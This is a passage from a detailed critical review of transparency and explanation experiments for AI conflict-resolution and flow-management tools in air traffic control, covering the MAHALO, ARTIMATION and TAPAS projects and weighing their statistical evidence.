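| Optimised | The largest rise | The largest fall | Fell |

The fall for optimised advice supports the exposure theory, and the rise for group advice supports the substitution theory. The fall for personal advice is hard to explain by exposure, and substitution could explain it only as an effect of clutter. Choosing between the theories would also require knowing whether the gap between personal and optimised advice widened or narrowed, but the paper gives only the direction of the changes, not their size. It could not easily have used the raw ratings anyway, because the researchers had converted them into distances from each controller's own average. This removes the difference between generous and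 harsh raters, but it also gives a controller who rated everything between 70 and 75 as much weight as one who used the whole scale.

The target CPA might explain the pattern. According to Westin and colleagues, the group advice was close to the average of the personal models, so many controllers would have found its target reasonable once the text displayed it. The personal advice came from a few inconsistent solutions, and its target may have looked less like a controller's normal margin than the turn alone had. Seeing the target would also explain why optimised advice lost support among controllers who wanted a different margin.

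*A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) offers another possible reason for the fall in agreement with personal advice. A controller's habitual solution can be inefficient, and a transparent display can make the inefficiency obvious enough for the controller to reject that solution when it is offered as advice. The survey presents this as a finding of the MAHALO team's 2020 paper, but that paper appeared before the team ran its experiment.

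It may be unwise to explain the interaction at all, because it could be due to chance. If the 16 interaction tests were independent and no real interaction existed, at least one would produce a p-value of .011 or lower about 16% of the time. For someone who cared only about agreement from the start, only four tests would count, and the probability would be about 4%. Even then, the pattern appeared in one country and in only one of the four conflicts.

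### The controller's preferred margin

Westin and colleagues next looked for differences between controllers. In the pre-test, controllers' average separation margins had tended to form two clusters, so for each conflict the researchers split the controllers into two equal groups by how far their average margin was from the CPA that the optimised advice aimed for. Each Italian group had nine controllers and each Swedish group had seven. The researchers compared only the groups' responses to optimised advice.

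The paper describes a recurring pattern in which, as the display showed more, controllers whose margins were close to the target responded as well as before or better, while those farther away generally responded worse. The clearest example is the Italian 134-degree conflict, where the optimised advice aimed for a CPA of 7.7 miles. With the full display, the closer group changed the CPA by a median of 0 miles and the farther group by a median of 2.57. The closer group also accepted the advice more readily (p = .014). The paper does not say whether the farther group increased or reduced the CPA, but most of them presumably increased it, because a reduction of 2.57 miles would leave barely more than the legal minimum.

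In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, both groups reduced the separation from the 10.5-mile target. With the full display, the closer group cut it by a median of 1.05 miles and the farther group by 3.24, which would leave roughly 9.5 and 7.3 miles, both well above the minimum. These controllers seem to have found the software too cautious, whereas the usual worry is that optimised advice is not cautious enough.

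The Italian 68-degree conflict comes closest to showing an effect of exposure. With only the line, the farther group agreed with the optimised advice more than the closer group did (p = .031). The farther group's usual margins were more than 2.5 miles from the target of 6.6, so they must normally have left more than 9 miles. When the text showed the target, the closer group agreed more, but this difference was not significant (p = .094). Controllers who wanted a wide margin may have been content with the advice until they learned how close the aircraft would pass.

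The split is in effect a second measure of conformance. For a controller who normally leaves 7 miles, advice that aims for 6.6 is familiar in at least one respect, whichever model produced it. If showing the target helps when the margin matches and hurts when it doesn't, the result fits the exposure argument's prediction. This comparison also makes more sense than comparing the three labels, since some controllers' personal and optimised advisories were nearly the same.

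### How much the split can support

The evidence for the pattern is weaker than the description suggests. The researchers compared the two groups on seven measures, three displays and four conflicts, for a total of 84 comparisons. Eleven were significant (see table), and chance alone would produce about four. Ten of the eleven favoured the closer group.

| Display | Italy, 68 degrees | Italy, 134 degrees | Sweden, 68 degrees | Sweden, 134 degrees |
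|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Agreement (higher in the farther group) | None | Response time | Similarity, understanding |
| Line and diagram | None | None | Workload | None |
| Line, diagram and text | Understanding | Acceptance, CPA change, similarity | None | Agreement, CPA change |

One of the eleven results looks like a reporting error. The Mann-Whitney test compares every controller in one group with every controller in the other and counts how often the first scores higher. For agreement in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the paper reports a count (U) of 16 and a z-score of −2.16. With two groups of seven, that count would give a z-score of about −1.1 and a p-value near .3. The reported figures fit two groups of nine, the size of the Italian groups. The agreement result in the Italian 68-degree conflict also has the same p-value but the opposite direction, so the researchers may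 have copied a figure into the wrong place.

The 84 comparisons are far from independent. A controller made only one decision about optimised advice on each display in each conflict, so the comparisons describe just twelve sets of decisions. The three significant results in the Italian 134-degree conflict all come from the same 18 decisions, and a controller who changed an advisory a lot would naturally also score low on acceptance and rate it as unlike their own solution. The ten significant results are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the comparisons were independent, in which case chance would produce that many about 1% of the time. Probably only the difference in CPA changes in the Italian 134-degree conflict is strong enough to survive a strict correction for 84 comparisons.

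The table also shows little sign that the groups diverged as the display showed more. Four of the differences appeared with only the line, one with the diagram and six with the text. In the Swedish 134-degree conflict, the closer group already found the optimised advice more familiar and easier to understand when it saw only the line. Westin and colleagues name this conflict as an exception to the farther group's worsening response.

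The researchers compared the groups separately on each display. They did not test whether the difference between the groups was larger on one display than on another, which they would have needed to do to show that transparency caused the groups to diverge. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, the differences in acceptance and CPA changes ran in the same direction on all three displays but were significant only with the text. The differences may really be larger with the text, or they may have reached significance there by chance.

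How the researchers grouped controllers adds to the uncertainty, because the cutoff between "closer" and "farther" varied by conflict. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, a controller 1.0 miles from the target counted as closer and one 1.1 miles away as farther. In the 68-degree conflict, a controller 2.2 miles away would have counted as closer. The researchers also did not assign margins at random. Controllers who leave wide gaps may also differ in experience or in which aircraft they like to turn, and any of these could affect their response.

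The split supports the view that controllers' margins are fairly stable. Those who had left a different margin in the pre-test often restored a similar one when they received optimised advice four to six weeks later. The target CPA is therefore a plausible reason for changing an advisory, whether or not the text drew their attention to it. Controllers could also change the margin without rejecting the rest of the advice, by adjusting the heading slightly.

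### What transparency should be for

Westin and colleagues set out to test whether transparency would make controllers respond more favourably, but their results led them to question that aim. They argue that an explanation should raise acceptance of a good solution and lower acceptance of a poor one. What counts as a good solution depends partly on the controller, so an explanation cannot be expected to raise acceptance in general. They conclude that a better aim is to give controllers enough understanding to make an informed decision about whether the advice suits the situation.

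According to the CORDIS summary of the project, if advisory software works badly, showing controllers its inner workings should make them agree with it less. Transparency should therefore "optimize" acceptance and agreement, which may mean reducing them.

This is a reasonable standard, but MAHALO could not show that the displays met it. The researchers varied how well the advice suited controllers, but they did not include deliberately bad advisories that a well-informed controller should reject. A controller who widened a 6.6-mile gap to 9 miles may have made a better-informed decision, or may have followed a habit and made the detour longer. Acceptance and agreement cannot distinguish the two. The understanding ratings also did not rise as one would expect if controllers had become better informed.

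The change of aim also leaves the original problem unsolved. A controller who understands that the software targets 6.6 miles, and still prefers 9, has knowingly rejected the more efficient solution. If the software is meant to save distance, somebody still has to persuade the controller or adapt the software to the preference.

CORDIS raises another problem with using acceptance as a measure. An advisory gives the controller a reference point, so it can influence the solution even when the controller changes it. A MAHALO controller who would normally have turned both aircraft slightly might have settled for adjusting the single advised turn, so a small adjustment may hide a larger disagreement than the acceptance scale records. The controller also has extra work, because they have to read the advisory and compare it with their own plan.

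The project's later publications draw firmer conclusions than the results allow. Cocchioni and colleagues write that the results point to the greatest benefit from highly conformal automation with low transparency, a combination the team had nicknamed "confusing", and that transparency is not required as long as the system is doing the right thing. Swedish controllers did seem to understand personal advice without help, so the nickname hardly fits their experience. But in the Italian 68-degree conflict, controllers preferred optimised advice to personal advice, even when they saw only the line. The conclusion also depends on knowing in advance that the system is doing the right thing, which a controller can't always judge from a line on the screen.

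Cocchioni and colleagues also state that basing advice on the group's preferences adds no benefit. This fits the Swedish 68-degree conflict, where group advice did worst. But in the Swedish 134-degree conflict, controllers agreed with group advice significantly more than with optimised advice, and in the Italian 134-degree conflict, it was the only kind of advice they agreed with more when the display showed more information.

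The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European body that funded the project, lists a reduction in perceived workload among MAHALO's benefits. That claim rests on a single workload effect across four conflicts. SESAR's summary also describes the interaction between conformance and transparency as a non-significant trend, although the published paper reports one significant interaction. The summary is more accurate on this second point, given how many interactions the researchers tested.

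### Later evidence

Researchers have since returned to conformance more than to transparency. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* reviews 16 papers published between 2015 and 2024. MAHALO and the earlier experiment with nine trainees are the only experiments it describes that varied both conformance and transparency. The survey attributes MAHALO's inconsistent results to small samples or to controllers' inconsistency. It repeats the finding that controllers far from the optimised CPA accepted less and adjusted more as transparency increased, but leaves out the exceptions and the number of comparisons.

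The survey also describes an experiment by Guleria and colleagues that makes a cleaner comparison than MAHALO's, because its three kinds of advice lie along one scale instead of coming from unrelated models. A single machine-learning model provided the basis for advice that matched the controller's usual behaviour, advice that minimised travel time, and a compromise between them. The compromise was whichever of a range of possible solutions had the best weighted total for conformance and efficiency. Controllers favoured the conformal advice, with the compromise close behind and the most efficient advice less popular. This supports the general preference for familiar advice but does not show whether an explanation would have changed it.

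In another study, Guleria and colleagues compared two controllers closely. One solved conflicts very consistently and accepted the other's solutions only when they looked identical to their own. The second had less radar experience and sometimes adopted the first controller's solutions when they seemed more efficient. The researchers wonder whether conformance matters only once a controller has settled habits. Two controllers are too few to answer that, and MUFASA's results count against the idea, because controllers with an average of two and a half years in the job already accepted their own solutions much more often than their colleagues'.

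Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about when they would want an AI to explain its advice. The researchers asked them to imagine a busy sector in which an AI proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude, then presented eleven reasons for wanting an explanation. All eight wanted one when they had to write a report, and seven when they had to justify the decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the AI, or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Controllers were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment.

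The last answer agrees with MAHALO's finding that personal advice needed little explanation, but these controllers were describing what they would want and had no live traffic to manage. Controllers also usually write reports and brief supervisors after they have dealt with a conflict, when they have time to read, whereas MAHALO's controllers received their explanations while two aircraft were still converging.

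## ARTIMATION: showing what the algorithm searched

MAHALO's fullest display showed the controller a target CPA but not why the software had chosen that manoeuvre. ARTIMATION, another EU-funded project, tried to explain more of the choice. Its researchers displayed the many solutions the algorithm had tried before settling on one. According to CORDIS's *Catching up with ARTIMATION*, Mälardalen University in Sweden coordinated the project, which began in January 2021 and ran for two years. The researchers tested the displays on experts and students at ENAC, the French civil aviation school in Toulouse.

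### How the algorithm finds a solution

The advice came from a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. Engineers use such methods when there are too many combinations to check one by one. If each aircraft could make any of 40 manoeuvres, there would be 1,600 combinations for two aircraft and more than 100 million for five.

As Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe it, the algorithm works on a population of candidate solutions. Each candidate is a complete set of trajectories for the aircraft involved, some changed and some left alone. The algorithm scores every candidate on three criteria:

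- how long any remaining conflicts last
- how long the trajectories are
- how many changes of direction the controller would have to order

It then selects candidates to carry forward, mostly those with the best scores but also some weaker ones so that the search doesn't narrow too early. It changes the selected candidates by mutation, which alters a candidate at random (for example, by moving the point where an aircraft turns), and by crossover, which combines parts of two candidates.

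Suppose aircraft A and C are both on course to conflict with B. One candidate turns only A, sending it behind B, and another turns only C. Neither solves the whole problem, but crossover can produce a candidate that turns both. The algorithm scores the new candidates and repeats the process, often many times. It ran for 1,000 generations on one earlier problem with 50 aircraft. It usually finds a good solution, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

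The scoring criteria favour a particular style of solution. In the 20-mile crossing described in the section on the solution space diagram, the controller can turn A left by 29 degrees or turn both aircraft left by about 14.5 degrees. Suppose each aircraft has a 40-mile route and turns back halfway. Turning A alone adds 5.7 miles and takes two instructions, one to leave the route and one to return. Turning both adds 2.6 miles in total but takes four instructions. The algorithm's choice depends on how heavily its designers penalise instructions compared with distance.

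Experienced controllers in the ARTIMATION trial said the algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas they would sometimes move several to avoid penalising one flight too heavily. Some of its advice was therefore non-conformal for a reason the designers could have explained briefly. However, controllers said they were unsure about the algorithm's criteria, and none of the displays showed how it weighed them.

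### Black box, heat map and storyboard

The simplest display, which the researchers called the black box, showed only the chosen solution. It drew each aircraft's original and modified routes, marked the instructions along them in order and gave the smallest distance between the aircraft. It was more transparent than MAHALO's single line because it included the resulting separation.

The heat map also showed the solutions the algorithm had explored. The software blurred each candidate route into a band, added the bands together and drew contours around the areas where many overlapped. Green areas came from routes that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas from routes that brought them closer (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*).

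In one example with three aircraft, the map showed that an Air France flight could stay on its route or turn left, while a KLM flight and an easyJet flight had to turn left. The green area ended where a later turn would bring the aircraft too close together, so the controller could also see how late each turn could be.

The storyboard was a series of pictures showing where the aircraft would be as the controller gave each instruction. It could also include a less efficient alternative and a "limit solution", which showed what the controller would have to do if they did not act immediately. Because it could include an alternative, the storyboard was the closest of the three displays to a trade-off explanation. But the software chose the alternative, which might not be the one the controller had in mind.

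Fennedy and colleagues argue that these displays represent different levels of transparency rather than explanation, because each reveals more information without guaranteeing that the user understands it better. Hurter and colleagues distinguish between describing an AI system, helping users predict its output and helping them correct its errors, and say they could attempt only the description.

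### What was tried and what is possible

The heat map shows the routes that a search happened to sample, rather than what the geometry permits, as a constraint display like the solution space diagram does. The two look a little alike because both use coloured areas to separate good routes from bad ones.

| Area on the screen | Solution space diagram | Heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Marked unsafe | The aircraft would lose separation if the other aircraft flew straight on | The algorithm tried routes here that brought aircraft within 7 miles of each other |
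| Marked safe | No separate marking: everything outside the no-go zones is safe | The algorithm tried routes here that kept aircraft more than 7 miles apart |
| Left blank | Safe, if the aircraft can fly at that speed | The algorithm tried few or no routes here, or the software filtered them out |

The blank areas on the heat map matter most when a controller disagrees with the advice. The controller's preferred route may run through a blank area, and they cannot tell whether the route is unsafe, inefficient or untried by the algorithm. With the solution space diagram, controllers can check whether a heading they prefer is safe.

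Strong colour can mislead too. As the search converges on a solution, more of its candidates pass near the final route, so a dense green area partly reflects where the algorithm searched most. The search also involves chance, so a second run on the same traffic could produce a somewhat different map.

The heat map does have an advantage when several aircraft need to move. The solution space diagram handles one aircraft at a time and assumes that the others will fly straight on, whereas each of the algorithm's candidates covers all the aircraft. But this makes the colours harder to read. Cartocci and colleagues explain that where green and red overlap, one aircraft can pass through only if the other changes its route enough. A controller who picked a green route for each aircraft separately could still create a conflict.

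The designers hoped controllers could use the map to answer contrastive questions, such as whether a flight could turn left when the software advised turning right. The map can show that a left turn would bring two aircraft too close together, but if both turns are safe, it gives no reason for preferring one. The 7-mile threshold also builds in a preference about margins, so a controller content with 6 miles would see some legal routes in red.

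### The trial in Toulouse

Twenty-one people took part. The abstract of the 2024 paper lists 10 experts and 11 students, but its method section lists 11 experts and 10 students. The method section is probably right, because Cocchioni et al. and Cartocci et al. also report 11 experts and 10 students.

Seven of the experts were instructors, and the other four were former controllers who had moved into research or training. They had an average of 15 years' operational experience, mostly in en-route control. The students, whose average age was 22, were about to leave the school for their first control centres.

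The researchers adapted a recording of real traffic from 2016 to a fictitious training sector and added conflicts. They made some conflicts harder by involving more aircraft or changing the surrounding traffic, and asked three controllers to check the difficulty.

For each conflict, participants watched a 45-second video of the traffic. They then studied the advice on one of the displays for up to 60 seconds, and could move on after 30. After that, they drew the solution they wanted to use and filled in a questionnaire. Each person saw three conflicts with each display and used the first for practice. The researchers varied the order of the displays and which conflicts were paired with each display.

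After each conflict, participants rated from 1 to 5 how easy the solution was to understand and how well they understood why the system had generated it. They also said whether they agreed with the solution. After finishing with each display, they rated its usability, their confidence in using it, and its effect on their work and their awareness of the situation.

Participants also rated the interface's "acceptability", based on whether they liked it and wanted to use it in future. These ratings measure opinions of the tool, not acceptance of its advisories. Comparing the drawings with the advice could have shown how often people followed it, but the published papers do not make that comparison.

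### More information, lower ratings

The black box came out ahead on most of the ratings. The table gives the significant differences between displays.

| Rating | All 21 participants | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | Black box above heat map (p = .033) and storyboard (p < .001) | Black box above heat map (p = .021) and storyboard (p = .002) | None |
| Understanding | Black box above storyboard (p = .030) | None | None |
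| Usability | Black box above storyboard (p = .049) | Black box above storyboard (p < .001) | None |
| Trust | None | None | None |

The heat map contained everything in the black box, yet participants rated it less acceptable. If the coloured areas had merely been useless, participants could have ignored them and rated the two displays about the same, so they seem to have found the colours a hindrance.

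Students rated the tools higher than experts did on acceptability, trust, usability and the expected effect on their work, whichever display they used. They also agreed with the advice more often than experts did, and this difference was clearest with the heat map. Students were generally more willing to follow the software, so the difference does not show that the heat map persuaded them.

The result for understanding needs unpacking, because the researchers combined two questions. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, had earlier reported average answers to each question from nine experts:

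| Statement, and difficulty of the conflict | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand", easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| "The solution was easy to understand", hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Understood why the system generated it, easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Understood why the system generated it, hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The richer displays made the solution harder to take in and did not improve the experts' sense of why the software had chosen it. In the hard conflicts, where an explanation should help most, the three average ratings were identical. These are only nine people's ratings of their own understanding, but they give no sign that the displays helped controllers understand the choice, which substitution depends on.

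The 2022 paper nevertheless concludes that more explanation increased trust and awareness of the situation. The nine experts' average trust was 2.89 for the black box, 3.11 for the storyboard and 3.22 for the heat map. The gap between the black box and the heat map would disappear if three experts had each answered one point differently. Across all 21 participants, the researchers found no significant difference in trust between the displays.

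In the interviews afterwards, all 11 experts said they preferred the black box, though one also liked the idea of the heat map. The experts said the black box was straightforward and let them decide faster. Among the students, six preferred the black box, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

### A different answer from brain activity

The researchers also recorded participants' brain activity, hoping to catch immediate reactions that people might not report in a questionnaire. They used an electroencephalogram (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, and calculated an approach-withdrawal index:

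approach-withdrawal index = right frontal alpha activity − left frontal alpha activity

Alpha activity is a rhythm of roughly ten cycles a second that tends to weaken where the brain is more active. According to the theory behind the index, the left front of the brain is more active when something attracts a person, and the right front when something puts them off. When the left side is more active, its alpha activity is weaker, so the index rises. The researchers treated a higher index as a sign that the person was more willing to accept what they saw.

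The students' index was highest with the heat map (p = .1 against the black box and p = .07 against the storyboard). The experts' index was highest with the storyboard (p = .088 against the black box), although they all said they preferred the black box.

Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts said they preferred the black box because it resembled tools they already used. The experts may have reacted more favourably to the storyboard at first, before they thought about using it at work. That is possible, but none of the differences was significant, and the two groups favoured different displays. Even a reliable difference would be hard to interpret, since a colourful or unusual picture might attract someone without helping them resolve a conflict.

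The project planned to use such measurements. CORDIS describes a prototype that could adjust its transparency to the operator's workload, stress and acceptance. If the prototype had followed the trends in this index, it would have given the experts the storyboard, which none of them preferred.

Cartocci and colleagues later re-analysed the data for the black box and heat map only. The difference in the approach-withdrawal index was still not significant (p = .070). They also calculated a workload index by dividing frontal theta activity (a slower rhythm that rises with mental effort) by alpha activity further back in the brain. The index was significantly lower with the heat map (p = .034).

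That is the best evidence in the heat map's favour, and it counts against the idea that the extra colours overloaded participants. But they studied a fixed picture with no other traffic to manage. Lower mental effort could mean the heat map made the conflict easier to understand, or that participants engaged with it less. It is hard to tell which, because the researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately participants resolved the conflicts.

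The re-analysis also reports that participants were more willing to use the heat map than the black box (p = .048). This contradicts the 2024 paper, which found a significant preference for the black box using the same two questions and the same 21 people.

The earlier result fits the rest of the evidence better. The nine experts in the 2022 paper rated the black box about one point higher than the heat map on these questions, so the whole group could have preferred the heat map only if the students strongly preferred it. But Cartocci and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and students in how the display affected their answers.

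### Time, clutter and second thoughts

Most of the experts' complaints were about time. One said controllers have "one second to understand" a tool's proposal. Participants expected to spend longer checking advice that came with an explanation, and worried that they would lose track of other aircraft meanwhile. Hurter and colleagues conclude that designers should not give explanations when a controller has to decide very quickly.

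The heat map also covered other information on the radar picture. Experts found it hard to tell which routes belonged to which aircraft and which pair was in conflict. They objected to the red areas because red on a controller's screen means something needs immediate action. They thought the storyboard would need a second screen.

Designers can show less of what an algorithm considered. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, marking the relevant aircraft was enough for controllers to spot an overcautious agent.

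Some students liked the heat map because it did not push them towards a single answer. They could use it to find their own solution, or to avoid bad weather that the algorithm had not considered. Controllers might value a constraint display for much the same reason. The students also recognised that using the heat map this way took longer in complicated conflicts.

Many participants saw little need for advice in a conflict between two aircraft, which they could easily solve themselves. They thought advice would be more useful with three or more aircraft, or under heavy workload, but they found the heat map and storyboard less practical in those situations because there was more to read and less time to read it.

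Participants generally thought the software's solutions were good, but advice that differed from their own plan made them reconsider. The experts tended to treat their own solution as the standard. Students weighed their own solution and the software's more equally, and more often said that a mismatch made them doubt themselves. One controller was reluctant to accept any solution he had not devised, because he might not be able to recover quickly if something went wrong.

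That last objection is hard to answer with a better picture of the search. A controller who works out a solution knows what to watch for and what to do if a pilot turns late. Someone who takes over a finished solution has to rebuild that knowledge, even if they can see that the solution is safe. The storyboard's limit solution might help a little, because it shows what to do after a delay, but the trial did not test recovery from problems.

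Participants were much more positive about using the displays in training, when there would be time to compare and discuss solutions. They thought the richer displays would be best for training, and that trainees could switch to a plainer one once they had learned how the algorithm worked. Two participants warned that beginners might copy the software before developing their own strategies.

### What the trial could not test

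Participants had at least 30 seconds to study each display, far longer than controllers in the MUFASA experiment usually took to respond, and only one conflict to think about. If the heat map and storyboard could not persuade participants under such easy conditions, they would probably do worse in a busy sector.

The trial also favoured the black box because participants had little training and it was the closest to tools they already knew. A controller who had used the heat map for several weeks might read it at a glance. Some experts said they would need to know more about how the algorithm worked before they could trust it, so their low ratings may partly reflect a short briefing.

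Unlike in real traffic control, participants drew a solution and then moved on without giving instructions to pilots or seeing whether it worked. How cluttered or clear a display looked in this test may therefore not indicate how well it would help controllers notice problems and avoid mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation gave participants little sense of how the tools would affect their real work.

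The trial also did not vary conformance. The researchers did not record how each participant would have solved the conflicts without advice, so they could not separate advice that matched the participant's own solution from advice that did not. An explanation might have been a nuisance when the advice matched but useful when it did not, and the averages would hide this. The interviews suggest that disagreement with the advice was a problem, but they do not show whether any of the displays made it better or worse.

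Some of the project's published conclusions go beyond this evidence. The 2024 paper says that decision aids tailored to individuals were well received and increased acceptance, but the trial included no such aids, and participants had only expressed interest in them. CORDIS states that the project's approach shortened training, but the trial did not measure training times.

### Explaining predicted delays

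ARTIMATION also built a tool to predict how late a flight would take off. CORDIS's *Building trust in air traffic management AI* gives the prototype's accuracy as 90%, but doesn't say how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate. The researchers used three existing methods, SHAP, LIME and DALEX, to estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. A bar chart showed factors that increased the delay in red, factors that reduced it in green and the predicted delay in blue. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers preferred DALEX and found it more usable, but complained that all three methods picked out factors with little operational relevance. Only nine people took part in this evaluation. The controllers' complaint suggests that even a correct explanation of a model's calculation can be of little use to them if the model relies on factors they would not consider themselves.

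## TAPAS: explaining learned decisions in traffic flow and conflict resolution

TAPAS, a third EU-funded project, built one program that decided which flights to delay and another that resolved conflicts in the air. ARTIMATION's delay tool, by contrast, only predicted how late a flight would leave. In some tests, both TAPAS programs carried out their decisions without waiting for human approval. CRIDA, a Madrid research centre linked to Spain's air navigation service, ENAIRE, led the project from 2020 to 2022.

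*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, by Valle, Lema and colleagues, describes both prototypes and the tests with operators. The researchers chose two tasks that allow very different amounts of time for an explanation. A flow manager plans traffic the day before the flights and can study a decision for a while, but an executive controller has minutes at most.

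### Planning the day before

A sector's capacity is the largest number of flights that may enter it in an hour. TAPAS counted a sector as a hotspot when planned entries exceeded 110% of its capacity, so a sector with a capacity of 40 would become a hotspot at 45 flights. A flow manager can delay flights on the ground, cap their altitude so they pass below the crowded sector, or rearrange the sectors.

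*Explaining deep reinforcement learning decisions in complex multiagent settings* (Kravaris, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) explains how the software learned to choose delays and altitude caps. The simulation covers a whole day of traffic over Spain, with more than 6,500 flights, in ten-minute steps. At each step before take-off, a flight can receive up to 10 more minutes of delay. The same neural network makes the decisions for every flight, using information such as the flight's existing delay, the sectors it will cross and the hotspots it is in.

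The network learned by a form of Q-learning, the method MAHALO used to tune its optimised advice. It learned a Q-value for each possible delay, which is its estimate of how good that option is. Each flight's score depended on whether it was still in a hotspot:

in no hotspot: score = C − delay / maximum delay

in a hotspot: score = −K × minutes in hotspots / length of the longest flight

C and K are positive constants. If the maximum delay were 120 minutes, a flight that avoided every hotspot after a 30-minute delay would score C − 0.25. The network therefore learned to prioritize getting flights out of hotspots over keeping delays short.

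Kravaris and colleagues tested it on three of the busiest days of 2019. The figures are averages over repeated runs.

| Day | Hotspots at the start | Left after delays only | Left after delays and altitude caps | Average delay per flight, delays only | Average delay per flight, with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 38.4 | 38.2 | 13.0 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| 8 July | 79 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 11.4 minutes | 11.1 minutes |
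| 14 July | 92 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 10.7 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

On those days, planners actually imposed an average delay of about 3 minutes per flight and left 99, 81 and 74 hotspots. The software cleared far more hotspots but imposed roughly four times the delay. Kravaris and colleagues caution that the two sets of results are not directly comparable, partly because planners today leave many hotspots for controllers to deal with on the day.

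The software also dealt with the whole country at once, which was unfamiliar to flow managers, who usually take one overloaded sector at a time. If delaying some flights created a new hotspot, it could then delay a flight that had not originally been in any hotspot.

### From the network's choice to the screen

An operator cannot tell from the network's weights why it made a choice, so the researchers trained decision trees to copy its choices. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of simple tests, such as whether a flight's existing delay is under 1.56 minutes. The researchers trained eleven trees, one for each delay option from 0 to 10 minutes, and each tree learned to predict the Q-value that the network would give that option.

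Kravaris and colleagues give the example of a morning flight that was in three hotspots and already had one minute of delay. Its explanation took four steps to produce:

1. The software collected the flight's data, including its hotspots, their times and the 19 minutes it would spend in its first sector.
2. The network estimated the Q-value of all eleven options and chose the highest, which was one more minute of delay.
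3. The software ran the same data through the tree for one minute and listed the tests along the way as arguments for the decision. It did the same with the tree for no extra delay and listed those tests as counterarguments.
4. The display showed the decision as a row in a table, with the added delay, the range of values that satisfied each test and the flight's actual value.

The two trees used these facts about the flight, in order of importance:

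| Arguments for one more minute | Counterarguments, for no extra delay |
|---|---|
| It is in three hotspots | Its first hotspot is in the first sector it crosses |
| Its first hotspot is in the hour from about 8:40 | Its second hotspot is in the second sector it crosses |
| It already has one minute of delay | Its second hotspot is in the hour from about 8:20 |
| Its third hotspot is in the hour from about 8:40 | Its third hotspot is in the hour from about 8:40 |
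| It will spend 19 minutes in its first sector | It already has one minute of delay |

The first column shows the operator which facts mattered, but not what the extra minute would achieve, such as whether the flight would then miss a hotspot. The second column is harder to interpret. Its tests show how the tree estimated the value of no extra delay, but they could have led to either a high or a low estimate, so they are not necessarily reasons against the decision. The example also leaves out the two Q-values, which would show how close the choice was.

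This explanation covers a single ten-minute step. Iberia flight IBE3340 built up 100 minutes of delay through 23 decisions, each with its own list. The lists can be much longer than five items, because the trees were up to 35 tests deep.

The trees chose the same delay as the network about 90 to 98% of the time. That rate is high for individual decisions, but a flight can involve many of them. If the trees matched 95% of decisions and the mismatches were independent, they would match all 23 of IBE3340's decisions only about 31% of the time. Most flights need no extra delay at most steps, so even a tree that always chose "no delay" might often match the network. The overall percentage therefore doesn't show how well the trees copied the decisions an operator would ask about.

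The flow manager saw all this on two screens. One showed the planning tool, with charts of demand in each sector and a way to try out measures before applying them. The other showed the explanations, starting with a table of sectors and hours. A red line in the table marked every hotspot. From the table, the flow manager could open a sector, pick a flight and follow its delay step by step.

### Resolving conflicts in the air

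*Automating the Resolution of Flight Conflicts* (Vouros, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2022) describes the second prototype, which had no separate component for explaining its decisions. Every 30 seconds, the prototype received new radar positions and flight plans from the system that Spanish controllers use and projected level flights ten minutes ahead. When it found a conflict, it chose from 32 actions for each aircraft. These included turning 10 or 20 degrees, changing speed by 7 knots, climbing or descending one level, flying straight to a later waypoint and doing nothing.

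It too learned from scores in a simulation, using scenarios built from real traffic near Barcelona. The largest penalties were 10 points for each imminent loss of separation and 5 for each actual one. There were smaller penalties for changing course or speed and for missing the planned exit point. The score did not reward the software for matching a controller's choices.

The network decided what to do with each aircraft by combining its data with data about the aircraft it was in conflict with. It gave each of them an attention weight:

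weight of aircraft *j* = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all the aircraft considered

The network computes these scores itself as a measure of relevance. Suppose it is choosing an action for aircraft A and scores B at 2, A itself at 1 and C at 0. The weights are then 67% for B, 24% for A and 9% for C. Vouros and colleagues planned to show such weights as a heat map when an aircraft had several conflicts. A controller could see from the map that B mattered most, but not why the software would turn A left instead of right.

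In tests on six new scenarios, the best version resolved 90% of the conflicts. It gave an average of 2.5 instructions per scenario and added about a third of a mile to the path of each aircraft it moved. An earlier version, trained on 30 scenarios instead of 36, resolved 67%. A controller would still have to watch for the conflicts that the best version missed.

When Vouros and colleagues asked controllers what they wanted to know, the controllers said they wanted to see how the software had assessed the conflict, what each possible action would lead to, and how it ranked the actions. The researchers decided to keep the display brief and let controllers request more detail, because showing everything all the time might add more workload than the extra detail justified.

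The display had two tables. One listed each conflict, with the aircraft involved, the time until it began, the time of the closest point of approach and red bars for its severity. The other ranked possible instructions by how likely they were to solve the conflict. The software also calculated the extra distance and any new conflicts that each instruction would cause.

This table is closer to a trade-off explanation than MAHALO's text was. A controller who would turn aircraft A left, but sees that option ranked below a right turn for B, can compare the consequences of the two. But the table doesn't show how the software weighed those consequences.

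### When the software acts first

TAPAS tested three levels of automation from the European plan for modernising air traffic management. At levels 1 and 2, the software offers increasing support, but a person still starts every action. At level 3, the software carries out its own decisions while a person monitors it.

At level 3, a controller accepts the software's decision by doing nothing. If the software has turned B, the turn stands unless the controller reverses it, whereas B flies straight on if the controller ignores an advisory to turn it. A controller who lets the turn stand may agree with it, may not have examined it, or may think that reversing it would cause more trouble than it is worth.

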